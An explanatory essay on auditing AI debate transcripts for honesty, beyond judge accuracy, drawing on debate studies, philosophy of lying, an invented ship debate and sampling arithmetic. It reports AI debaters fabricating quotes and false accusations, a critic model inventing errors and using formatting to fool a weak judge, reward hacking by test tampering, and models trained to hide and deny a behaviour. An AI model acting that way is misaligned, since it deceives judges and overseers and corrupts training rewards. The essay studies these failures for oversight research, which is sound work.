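# Measuring the honesty of transcripts, not only judge accuracy, in AI debate experiments

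## What debate experiments report

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two debaters argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks an answer. Either people or language models can fill each role. Researchers run debates on questions whose answers they already know, and the usual headline result is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

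Judge accuracy does not measure how the debaters argued. A debater can invent a fact, leave out the sentence that reverses a passage's meaning, or let an opponent's falsehood pass, and the judge may still choose correctly. The transcript, which is everything the debaters say that the judge can read, including quotations, provides evidence of this conduct. Someone who has both the transcript and the ground truth (the correct answer, or the source text or solution used to check a statement) can count the false claims. This count is separate from judge accuracy, and it matters because the people who proposed debate wanted honest debaters as well as correct verdicts.

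### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out a weakness in training by human approval, which is that people can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one. For harder questions, they proposed a game in which two debaters see the question and each state an answer. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

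Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their clearest example is a debate about how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit, where the judge cannot count them. Alice must state a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her overall total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so Bob names that half and Alice has to split it again. This continues until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With a limit of one billion, this takes about thirty splits. Alice has to state more false totals to defend her first one, while Bob only has to identify a false half at each split.

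Complexity theory gives a general version of the argument. Without an opponent's help, a judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The authors offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and no trained model debates perfectly.

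Based on the central claim, they hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone), both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Two rules supported this. Debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The judge also decides who said "the most useful true thing" rather than which answer is right. The authors suggested that judges punish a debater whose opponent exposes a misleading statement, even though this would leave the original question unanswered.

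Real debaters only come close to optimal play, and the authors concede that they have no solid argument that such debaters will be honest. A losing debater has a reason to gamble, for example by lying. Two debaters who had both learned to be honest might also lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would then give a debater an advantage again.

Their own experiment was much simpler than the proposal. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit, each claimed a different label for it, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels the debaters chose. The experimenters decided in advance which debater would lie, and neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the only possible false claim was the label. Later experimenters kept the fixed sides but let the debaters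 write freely, which allows many more kinds of false claim.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with people. Their 19 participants came mostly from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions, and were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Both debaters read the story, but the judge did not. Each debater had an assigned side. One had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer.

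A turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge could also ask questions at that point.

Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's side. The judge's score was the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. For example, if the judge continues for two extra rounds and stops at 80% for the correct answer, the judge scores −0.42, the debater on the correct side −0.32, and the debater on the wrong side −2.32. The scoring did not check whether the debaters' statements were true, so a debater who got the judge to 80% with a made-up detail would also score −0.32.

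Michael and colleagues acknowledge two departures from the 2018 proposal. They assigned sides to guarantee that one debater was defending the truth. They also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses, because honest people misread stories and a judge often cannot tell a lie from a mistake. Both choices make sense for testing whether a judge can find the right answer, but they mean that the judge rules only on the answer and no longer partly on honesty, as under the 2018 rules. Judges still turned against debaters they caught in an obvious lie, but at least one debater on the correct side lied on purpose anyway, thinking it would help.

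For comparison, the experimenters used consultancy, in which a single expert with no opponent argues to the judge for an answer that is wrong half the time. The consultant gets double the space per turn, so the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human approval, where a model learns to sound right to someone who cannot check. Judges were correct in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

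When the same team replaced the debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage, with judge accuracy at 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a different result with language models, again on QuALITY stories. Their debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, and the whole transcript was capped at 900 words. A tool marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Judge accuracy was as follows:

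| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| No expert at all | 48% | 60% |

These debaters are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the percentages are history. The design is still in use.

### Judge accuracy, win rate and calibration

Three numbers recur in this literature, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer the experimenters know is correct. Khan and colleagues compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has the stronger debater. For consultancy, they average accuracy across consultants arguing for the correct answer and consultants arguing for the wrong one.

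Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a particular debater's answer, correct or not. Because some answers are easier to defend, Khan and colleagues run each debate twice, with the sides swapped, and average the results. A hypothetical debater that wins 70 of 100 debates on the correct side and 40 of 100 on the wrong side has a win rate of 55%, which makes it more persuasive than its opponent. Win rate is attractive because researchers can calculate it without the ground truth, so they can use it to select debaters even on questions that nobody can answer.

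When Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness, judge accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. Debaters also won more often on the correct side than on the wrong side, and the gap grew with their skill. Khan and colleagues read this as a sign that, on these stories, telling the truth is easier than lying. That conclusion goes beyond the data, which compare assigned sides, because a debater on the correct side can still win with an invented detail. In another test, they removed quotations and judge accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to wrong-side debaters lying more easily, which is plausible, but they measured the judge's verdicts, not whether debaters lied.

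Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches their accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge who says 80% is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measure it by expected calibration error. They sort the judgments into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each band. Khan and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Lower is better for both.

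A hypothetical judge reports 90% confidence in ten verdicts and is right on seven, then reports 60% confidence in ten more and is right on six. Her accuracy is 65%. The gaps between her confidence and her accuracy in each group are 0.20 and 0, so her calibration error, the average gap, is 0.10. Her Brier score is 0.245.

Human judges in the 2023 experiment had a calibration error of 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. When they gave an answer in a debate a probability of 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time, so they were still overconfident at the high end. These results are useful for understanding judges, but they don't measure the debaters' statements.

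### The same outcome in 2026

Debaters have improved greatly since then, but the main outcome measured has not changed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The primary outcome was the accuracy of their decisions.

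The headline rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from one of the five experiments, in which 92 judges each read a debate and decided alone. Before the debate, 38 judges chose the correct statement. Afterwards 53 did, because 19 switched to it and four switched away. That change is statistically significant (p = .028), although 53 correct out of 92 is within the range expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which fell from 51% to 49% among 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

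Results with model judges were mixed. When no beliefs were planted in the judges beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues told debaters in the prompts that winning was "the primary objective" and required each to argue from an assigned premise "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". In one debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, the wrong-side debater had to argue from the premise that nobody had ever built an aircraft that could reliably reach the speed of sound. Carro and colleagues note that a debater with the false statement has to "construct supporting evidence" for it. The design very likely made false claims common in these transcripts, and the judges had no verified quotes to rely on. The paper doesn't include a count of false claims, which it didn't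 need for its own question of whether judges can overcome mistaken prior beliefs.

### Correct verdicts and honest strategies

A verdict is a choice between two answers, while a transcript runs to hundreds of words, so many different transcripts lead to the same verdict. The judge may be right because the debater on the correct side presented the evidence fairly, because that debater's fabrications were more convincing than the opponent's, or by luck.

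In the 2023 experiment, judges facing a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that the consultant may have lied badly enough for judges to notice. If so, its dishonesty raised judge accuracy.

They also collected something closer to a measure of honesty. After each session, debaters filled in a form rating, from 1 to 5, how accurately each side had represented the facts of the story. The results section covers accuracy, efficiency and calibration, but gives no figures for these ratings.

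Two debate protocols can match in judge accuracy and calibration but differ widely in how many false claims their transcripts contain. Suppose protocols A and B each produce 84 correct verdicts in 100 debates, and checkers find 20 false claims in the transcripts from A and 120 in those from B. Under A, all 20 could be in the 16 debates that the judge got wrong. Under B, it is hardly possible for all 120 to be in those 16. If no debate contains more than three false claims, at least 40 debates under B contain one or more, and at least 24 of those ended in a correct verdict.

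Someone who only wants answers to the 100 questions has no reason to prefer A, but anyone who wants to read the winning argument as an explanation, or to train debaters on their wins, has a strong reason to. Suppose debaters on the correct side made half of B's false claims, spread evenly over the debates. Winning debaters would then have made about 50 of those 60 claims, and training would reward those false claims.

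## Deciding which statements count as dishonest

An auditor, meaning anyone who scores transcripts for honesty, must first decide which statements count as dishonest. A lie, an honest mistake and a quotation cut short can all push a judge towards the wrong answer, but an auditor needs different evidence to identify each one. One short debate can show the differences.

### An invented debate about a ship

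In an invented story, a cargo ship called the *Halden* sets out across an ocean and then turns back. The passage that explains why reads:

> On the ninth day out, the engineer found fuel in the bilge. The captain ordered the crew to go on, but they refused until he had seen the leaking tank. Then they returned to their posts. The captain stood on the bridge until dawn. He wrote in the log: "We turn back for want of fuel, and for no other reason."

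The debaters argue about why the ship in a story turned back. The right answer is a fuel leak. Experimenters assign one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend a wrong answer, a mutiny. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge has not. No software verifies the debaters' quotations from the story, so the judge cannot tell a real quotation from a fake one.

In the first round, the leak debater gives the wrong day for the engineer's discovery and quotes the log entry in full. The mutiny debater invents an event and quotes half a sentence about the crew. In the second round, the mutiny debater accuses the leak debater of making up the log entry. The leak debater corrects the invented event and ignores everything else.

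| Statement | Debater | Check against the story | Category | Does the opponent dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer found the fuel on the eighth day | Leak | It was the ninth | Honest mistake | No |
| "We turn back for want of fuel, and for no other reason" | Leak | Genuine and complete | True | Yes, wrongly |
| The mate locked the captain in his cabin | Mutiny | The captain was on the bridge | False claim and lie | Yes |
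| "The crew refused the captain's order to go on" | Mutiny | Genuine, but stops before "until" | Selective quotation | No |
| The leak debater made up the log entry | Mutiny | The entry is in the story | False accusation and lie | No |
| "The captain stood on the bridge until dawn" | Leak | Genuine and complete | True | No |

The judge picks the leak, so the debate counts as a success for judge accuracy. But the judge may well also believe that the crew rebelled and that the winning debater forged a quotation. Three of the six statements are false: the wrong day, the locked cabin and the accusation of forgery. The table leaves out the two answers because the experimenters chose them, so a debater who has to say "there was a mutiny" gives no evidence about its honesty by saying it.

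### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

An auditor can find a false claim by comparing the transcript with the ground truth, but calling it a lie also requires knowing what the speaker believed. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling another person something the speaker believes is false, intending the other person to believe it.

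Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner still lied. Conversely, someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied, even if it has none. Using fact-checking to identify lies would therefore get both cases wrong.

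In the ship debate, the claims about the day and the locked cabin are both false. Only the cabin claim is a lie, assuming that the leak debater misremembered the day and the mutiny debater remembered where the captain was. Whoever writes an invented debate can decide what each debater remembered, but in a real transcript the two false claims look alike. The fact that one of them helps the speaker's case is only a hint of dishonesty, since honest people also make mistakes in their own favour.

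Some statements fall between a lie and a mistake. For example, a debater may say that an opponent's calculation contains an error with no idea whether it does. The traditional definition of lying excludes this bluff because the speaker doesn't believe the statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes philosophers who would count it as a lie because the speaker doesn't believe it is true either. An auditor with access to debaters' beliefs should record bluffs separately, because including them with lies or mistakes would inflate that category's total.

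A true statement can also deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but it implies that she hasn't seen him, when she went on a date with him the night before.

Selective quotation does the same thing with somebody else's words. The mutiny debater's quotation about the crew appears word for word in the story, so a program that matches quotations to the source would pass it. But the debater left out the rest of the sentence, in which the crew refuse only until the captain has looked at the tank, and that supports the leak explanation.

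Even this distinction depends on working out exactly what someone said. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jennifer Saul's 2012 book, *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, defines lying as saying something you believe to be false in a "warranting context", where speaking amounts to guaranteeing that the statement is true. One of her examples is President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If "is" covers only the present, he may have told the truth, although many listeners would have taken him to deny any past relationship too. Two auditors who read the tense differently would put the statement in different categories.

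Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, argues that there are no conceptual, empirical or moral reasons to distinguish lying from misleading. Saul keeps the distinction but denies that misleading someone is, in general, morally better than lying to them. Neither position would justify treating the cut quotation as a lesser offence than the invented cabin.

Counting them separately is still useful in practice. An auditor can check the cabin claim against the story alone, but has to judge what a reader would infer from the quotation, and auditors are more likely to disagree about that. A combined total could also hide a change in tactics, because it would stay the same if debaters learned to replace ten invented facts with ten misleading quotations.

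Omissions are harder to classify. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so it excludes them, but some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. The mutiny debater never mentions the fuel in the bilge, though few people would expect a debater to bring up evidence for the opposing answer.

### Tactics that a fact-check misses

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) is the best early record of dishonest debating. It describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, using short physics puzzles such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other used whatever means worked to defend a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most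 ten minutes. Its early, loosely structured debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant, and added a new question to take control of the discussion. A fact-checker would find nothing false in that reply. An auditor can record whether a debater answered a direct question, but an unanswered question is weak evidence of dishonesty because honest debaters also ask for clarification.

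Dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. If they did this persuasively, the honest debater ended up attacking their account instead of presenting a better one. Barnes and colleagues thought that honest debaters did worse in that position.

Another tactic was equivocation, changing what a word refers to partway through an argument. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not imply that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but displacement does not increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking.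 An auditor who checks each sentence separately and gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt each time will pass the whole argument.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy would not know how the argument had developed. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim about displacement. People cannot be copied, so the team had human debaters go back to the earlier point and commit to a meaning. Either way, an auditor can hold the speaker to the definition given.

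Sometimes an auditor can tell that an argument is wrong but not which sentence is false. In a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further, the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would. The honest side could not find the faulty step, but it was confident there was one because, assuming no energy is lost, a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible. An auditor in that position should record that the argument contains an error they could not locate, instead of scoring every sentence as true.

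### Debaters with assigned sides

Elizabeth Barnes played both debaters in the argument about the pipes, so her case for the wrong answer is not evidence that she is dishonest. A language model told to defend the mutiny is in a similar position. Little true evidence supports its answer, so its false claims may show only that it follows instructions. The same applies to the Claude Opus 4.5 debaters in the 2026 experiments, which had to argue from assigned premises.

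Philosophers do not usually count a false line in a play as a lie, because the actor does not intend the audience to believe it. Debates are less clear-cut, because a dishonest debater wants the judge to believe false statements. A closer comparison is Thomas Carson's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, of two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they will pay. Each knows that the other does this, so neither is guaranteeing that his statements are true, and on Carson's definition neither lies. A debate judge similarly knows that one debater is defending a wrong answer, but she does not know which one, and each debater claims to be the truthful one. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one debater was trying to make true claims, so the dishonest debater had to pose as the honest one to win, which seems closer to lying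 than the negotiators' bluffing does.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why role-play makes it hard to find clear examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In one example, from the model honesty test MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that every document was secure, which MASK would score as dishonest. But Gemini also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt was likely to have, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

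Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop that identity. By contrast, one sentence telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always ended the personas in the MASK prompts. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answers were not lies. The wording of a debate prompt could matter in the same way. "Argue that there was a mutiny" assigns the debater a side, but a debater told "There was a mutiny on the *Halden*" might believe it.

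False claims by debaters assigned the wrong answer are still worth counting, because they show what the judge faced and what the model can do when told to. Claims by debaters assigned the correct answer are better evidence of the model's own disposition, because those debaters have less need to invent anything. The human debater in the 2023 experiment who lied on purpose while defending the right answer is more revealing than debaters who made things up to defend a wrong one. Letting debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, would also provide better evidence.

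Researchers who build lie detectors face the same question about where a lie came from. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests detectors on models that follow a prompt to lie about facts they know, and separately on models trained to have a hidden behaviour. One of these trained models dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes. It reasons about this behaviour in its working but denies it when asked directly. The denial does not depend on a prompt to lie, so it is a better test of whether a detector works beyond role-play. Even so, the researchers chose the behaviour and trained the model to have it.

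### Scoring against truth, belief or instructions

An auditor can compare a statement with the facts, with what the speaker believed, or with what the experimenters told the speaker to do. The ship debate gets a different score each time, and the score for following instructions depends on what the instructions were:

| Standard | Statements that fail | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Wrong day, locked cabin, accusation of forgery | 3 |
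| Belief | Locked cabin, accusation of forgery | 2 |
| Instructions: "Win the debate" | None | 0 |
| Instructions: "Win, but say nothing you believe to be false" | Locked cabin, accusation of forgery | 2 |
| Instructions: "Win, but quote fairly" | Cut quotation | 1 |

Scoring statements against the truth is the easiest method to repeat because it needs only the transcript and the ground truth. The score describes what the judge read, but it treats a slip of memory and a deliberate invention alike. Scoring against belief comes closest to what most people mean by honesty, but it requires evidence of what the debater believed, which is hard to get from a model. Smith and colleagues expect known falsehoods, where a model believes one thing and says the opposite, to be easier to produce and study than strategic deception. They warn that role-play and changing beliefs complicate the study of known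 falsehoods too.

Scoring statements against a debater's instructions measures obedience. This is most useful when the instructions require honesty, because a lie then can't be explained as part of the debater's assigned role. Without such an instruction, a score of zero is very little evidence that the debater was honest.

One of Smith and colleagues' cases shows how far the standards can diverge. They gave the model Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice biology question. The prompt claimed that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and it allowed only a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. The answer was false, and Gemma apparently knew it, but it hardly deceived the user because it admitted this in the next sentence. That honest admission broke the instruction to reply with one letter.

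The cut quotation in the ship debate counts as honest if the standard is truth or belief, and as dishonest only if the debaters were asked to quote fairly. An auditor who uses any of these standards therefore needs to count misleading statements separately. Publishing the debaters' exact instructions with the results also helps readers tell whether a debater disobeyed them or was playing an assigned role.

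### Whether a critic may lie

Some researchers argue that one of the debaters does not need to be honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to play both generator and critic. The generator solves a mathematics problem, the critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge's decision sets the reward for both roles, and the critic gains whatever the generator loses.

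In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 post about this work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that only the generator's first answer is used after training, and everything the critic wrote is discarded. They compare the critic, whom they call Bob, to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that "Bob may lie". They think debate is still working correctly in that case if the generator's answer is correct and aligned, because they can trust a solution more when it can withstand every attack, fair or unfair. The training results offer some support for this, since the generator's accuracy still improved when a critic was inventing errors in front of a weakened judge.

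The comparison with lawyers does not justify lying. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact to a court or offer evidence that the lawyer knows to be false. Under similar guidance from the D.C. Bar, advocates do not vouch for the evidence in a case, but they must know their own assertions to be true or believe them after reasonable inquiry. A critic under these rules could attack every weak step in a solution and argue for the strictest reading of the problem, but it could not invent a quotation, as Kenton and colleagues' critic routinely did when the researchers weakened the judge.

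The critic's tricks could also corrupt the reward that trains the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The generator learns to produce correct solutions because of this 50-point gap. If the critic finds a fabricated objection that halves both rates, to 45% and 20%, the gap shrinks to 25 points. Training then gives the generator less reward for being correct and more for wording that protects it from that objection.

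Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge a version of this problem. Their critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find against the solution. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible response, the critic fooled the judge and the generator's accuracy collapsed. They fixed this with a length limit, but worry that the limit may also keep out substantive criticism. So even if we care only about the generator's answer, the critic's honesty matters whenever it affects the verdict.

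The generator and the critic are also the same model with different prompts, so discarding the critic's words does not remove what the model learned by writing them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main argument for debate is that rewarding a model for small acts of misbehaviour, such as tampering with the tests of its code, could teach it more generally that the ends justify the means. That argument seems to apply to fabricating quotations as well. The model may keep its dishonesty to the critic's role, but Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work. For now, their claim that a critic can be allowed to lie depends on an assumption nobody has tested in their setting.

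Their argument also does not cover debates that people read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest sometimes running the full debate after training, to catch bad behaviour by the generator. Anyone investigating an alarm would then have to rely on the critic's accusations. If the critic learned in training that false accusations are rewarded, many of the alarms will be false, and a real one will be easier to dismiss. A reader of the ship debate who wanted to know what happened on the voyage would also need both debaters to be honest.

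Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys, because a debater can choose, from the arguments that would win, one that also serves some other aim. The argument relies on a mathematical model of debate, so it shows that debaters have this opportunity, not that trained debaters take it. The paper recommends evaluating the information in transcripts as well as the correctness of verdicts. Even when a transcript has no false claims and the verdict is correct, an auditor may still need to check what it leads the reader to believe about matters other than the question debated.

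## Choosing and coding transcripts

After defining dishonesty, an auditor has to decide which debates to read. Debates that the judge got wrong are an obvious choice because something clearly failed in them, and researchers chose them in both of the main experiments on QuALITY stories. Their results show a good deal about why judges make mistakes, but very little about how often debaters say false things.

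### Two tables of wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy between people in which the judge picked the wrong answer, and tagged each one with its likely causes. They published percentages without totals, but the percentages are consistent with 24 debates and 25 consultancies. Khan and colleagues did the same for their final test, in which people made 953 judgements and got 161 wrong. Their percentages are consistent with 57 debates and 104 consultancies.

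The two sets of tags overlap enough to compare side by side. A dash means the tag did not exist or did not apply.

| Tag | Michael and colleagues, debates | Same, consultancies | Khan and colleagues, debates | Same, consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side used evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Correct side said something false and was exposed | 8% | 4% | – | – |
| Correct side used unverified quotes | – | – | 0% | 3% |
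| Correct side did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong-side consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Judge trusted a wrong-side consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | – | – | 14% |
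| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | – | – | 26% | 5% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one debate could get several tags. The table leaves out some tags, including those for flawed questions and confusing debates.

In both experiments, the most common tag for debates was poor use of evidence by the debater on the correct side (11 of 24 cases and 38 of 57), which is a lack of skill and unrelated to honesty. Khan and colleagues explain that the story often contained a passage that proved the right answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater quoted something else or repeated an old quotation.

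Only one tag in the two tables is about false statements. Michael and colleagues call it "Honest debater lies", and they applied it to two debates and one consultancy. The name is misleading, because "honest debater" means whoever had the correct answer to defend, and the definition requires only that this debater said something false and was exposed. The tag would therefore cover an exposed misreading of the story but not a deliberate lie that nobody noticed. Neither team had a tag for false statements by the debater on the wrong side, perhaps because they expected them. The tags for withheld evidence and missing rebuttals are relevant to honesty, but they record what the judge failed to obtain or what the correct side failed to say.

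These tags suited the researchers' own question of how to make judges more accurate. For example, in a third of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 experiment, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers. Requiring one more round would be an easy fix.

### What the selection leaves out

About 130 debates in the 2023 experiment and 792 judgements in the 2024 one got no tags because the judge was right. These cases probably contain a different amount of lying from the tagged ones, and the difference probably depends on who lied.

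Judges in the 2023 experiment tended to punish obvious lies, so they were more likely to reach the wrong verdict when the correct side told one and less likely to when the wrong side did. Because the table includes only wrong verdicts, it probably contains too few obvious lies by the wrong side and too many by the correct side. The 8% therefore can't be extrapolated to all debates. It is also based on only two cases out of 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 27%.

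Falsehoods that helped the correct side to win are missing altogether, because neither team looked for errors in debates with correct verdicts.

The selection also makes the tables weaker evidence of what causes errors. In the 2023 experiment, 46% of the wrongly judged debates showed poor use of evidence. If 40% of the correctly judged debates did too, that figure would be unremarkable, but if only 10% did, poor use of evidence would look like a real cause (both comparison rates are invented). Michael and colleagues expect this type of error to go away as debaters become more skilled, and Khan and colleagues call their debaters the bottleneck for accuracy. Both may well be right, but they needed this comparison to show it. Hindsight is also a problem, because a coder who knows that a debater lost can nearly always find a better quotation in a long story.

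Some researchers still sample only failures. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question and a final step combines their answers, with no judge choosing between assigned sides. Its error analysis covers 100 failed cases and attributes 65% of the errors to models reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. This sample can't show how often models reinforce wrong assumptions but still reach the right answer.

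Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a better example in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For the coding problems, they reviewed about 20 transcripts from each of four groups: right solutions the judge accepted, right ones it rejected, wrong ones it accepted and wrong ones it rejected.

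By reading correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B, when judging gpt-oss-120B, checked the solution for itself in 82% of them after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. The judge's overall score hardly changed, so the score alone would not have revealed that it had mostly stopped checking. They were studying how judges and critics behave, not whether debaters are honest, but an auditor could sample transcripts for honesty in the same way.

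To get a single rate for correct verdicts, they weighted accepted and rejected solutions by the number of transcripts reviewed. With about 20 of each, the two groups count equally, even if one is far more common in the experiment. An auditor who wants a rate for all debates has to weight each group by its number of debates in the experiment instead.

### A worked example of sampling

In a hypothetical experiment, the judge is right in 840 of 1,000 debates. Coders read a random sample of 100 debates with correct verdicts and another of 100 with wrong verdicts. They find at least one false claim in 30 debates from the first sample and 60 from the second.

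| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates in the experiment | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Debates coded | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Coded debates with a false claim | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Estimated debates with a false claim | 252 | 96 | 348 |

The overall rate is 0.84 × 0.30 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 34.8%. An auditor who read only the wrong verdicts would report 60%. Pooling the two samples without weights gives 90 out of 200, or 45%, which is also too high because wrong verdicts make up half of the pooled sample but only 16% of the experiment.

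False claims are twice as common in debates with wrong verdicts as in those with correct ones. But there are so many more debates with correct verdicts that an audit of wrong verdicts alone would miss 252 of the estimated 348 debates with false claims, or 72%.

The margin of error comes from the same weights. The standard error is

√(0.84² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.16² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.039

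Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 27% and 43%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the debates with correct verdicts, because each coded debate in that group represents 8.4 debates, compared with 1.6 in the other group.

An even split therefore estimates the overall rate less precisely than a proportional one. If the coders had read 168 transcripts with correct verdicts and 32 with wrong ones, in proportion to the experiment, the margin for the overall rate would fall to about 6 points, but the margin for wrong verdicts would rise from 10 points to 17. An even split makes more sense for an auditor who mainly wants to compare the two groups.

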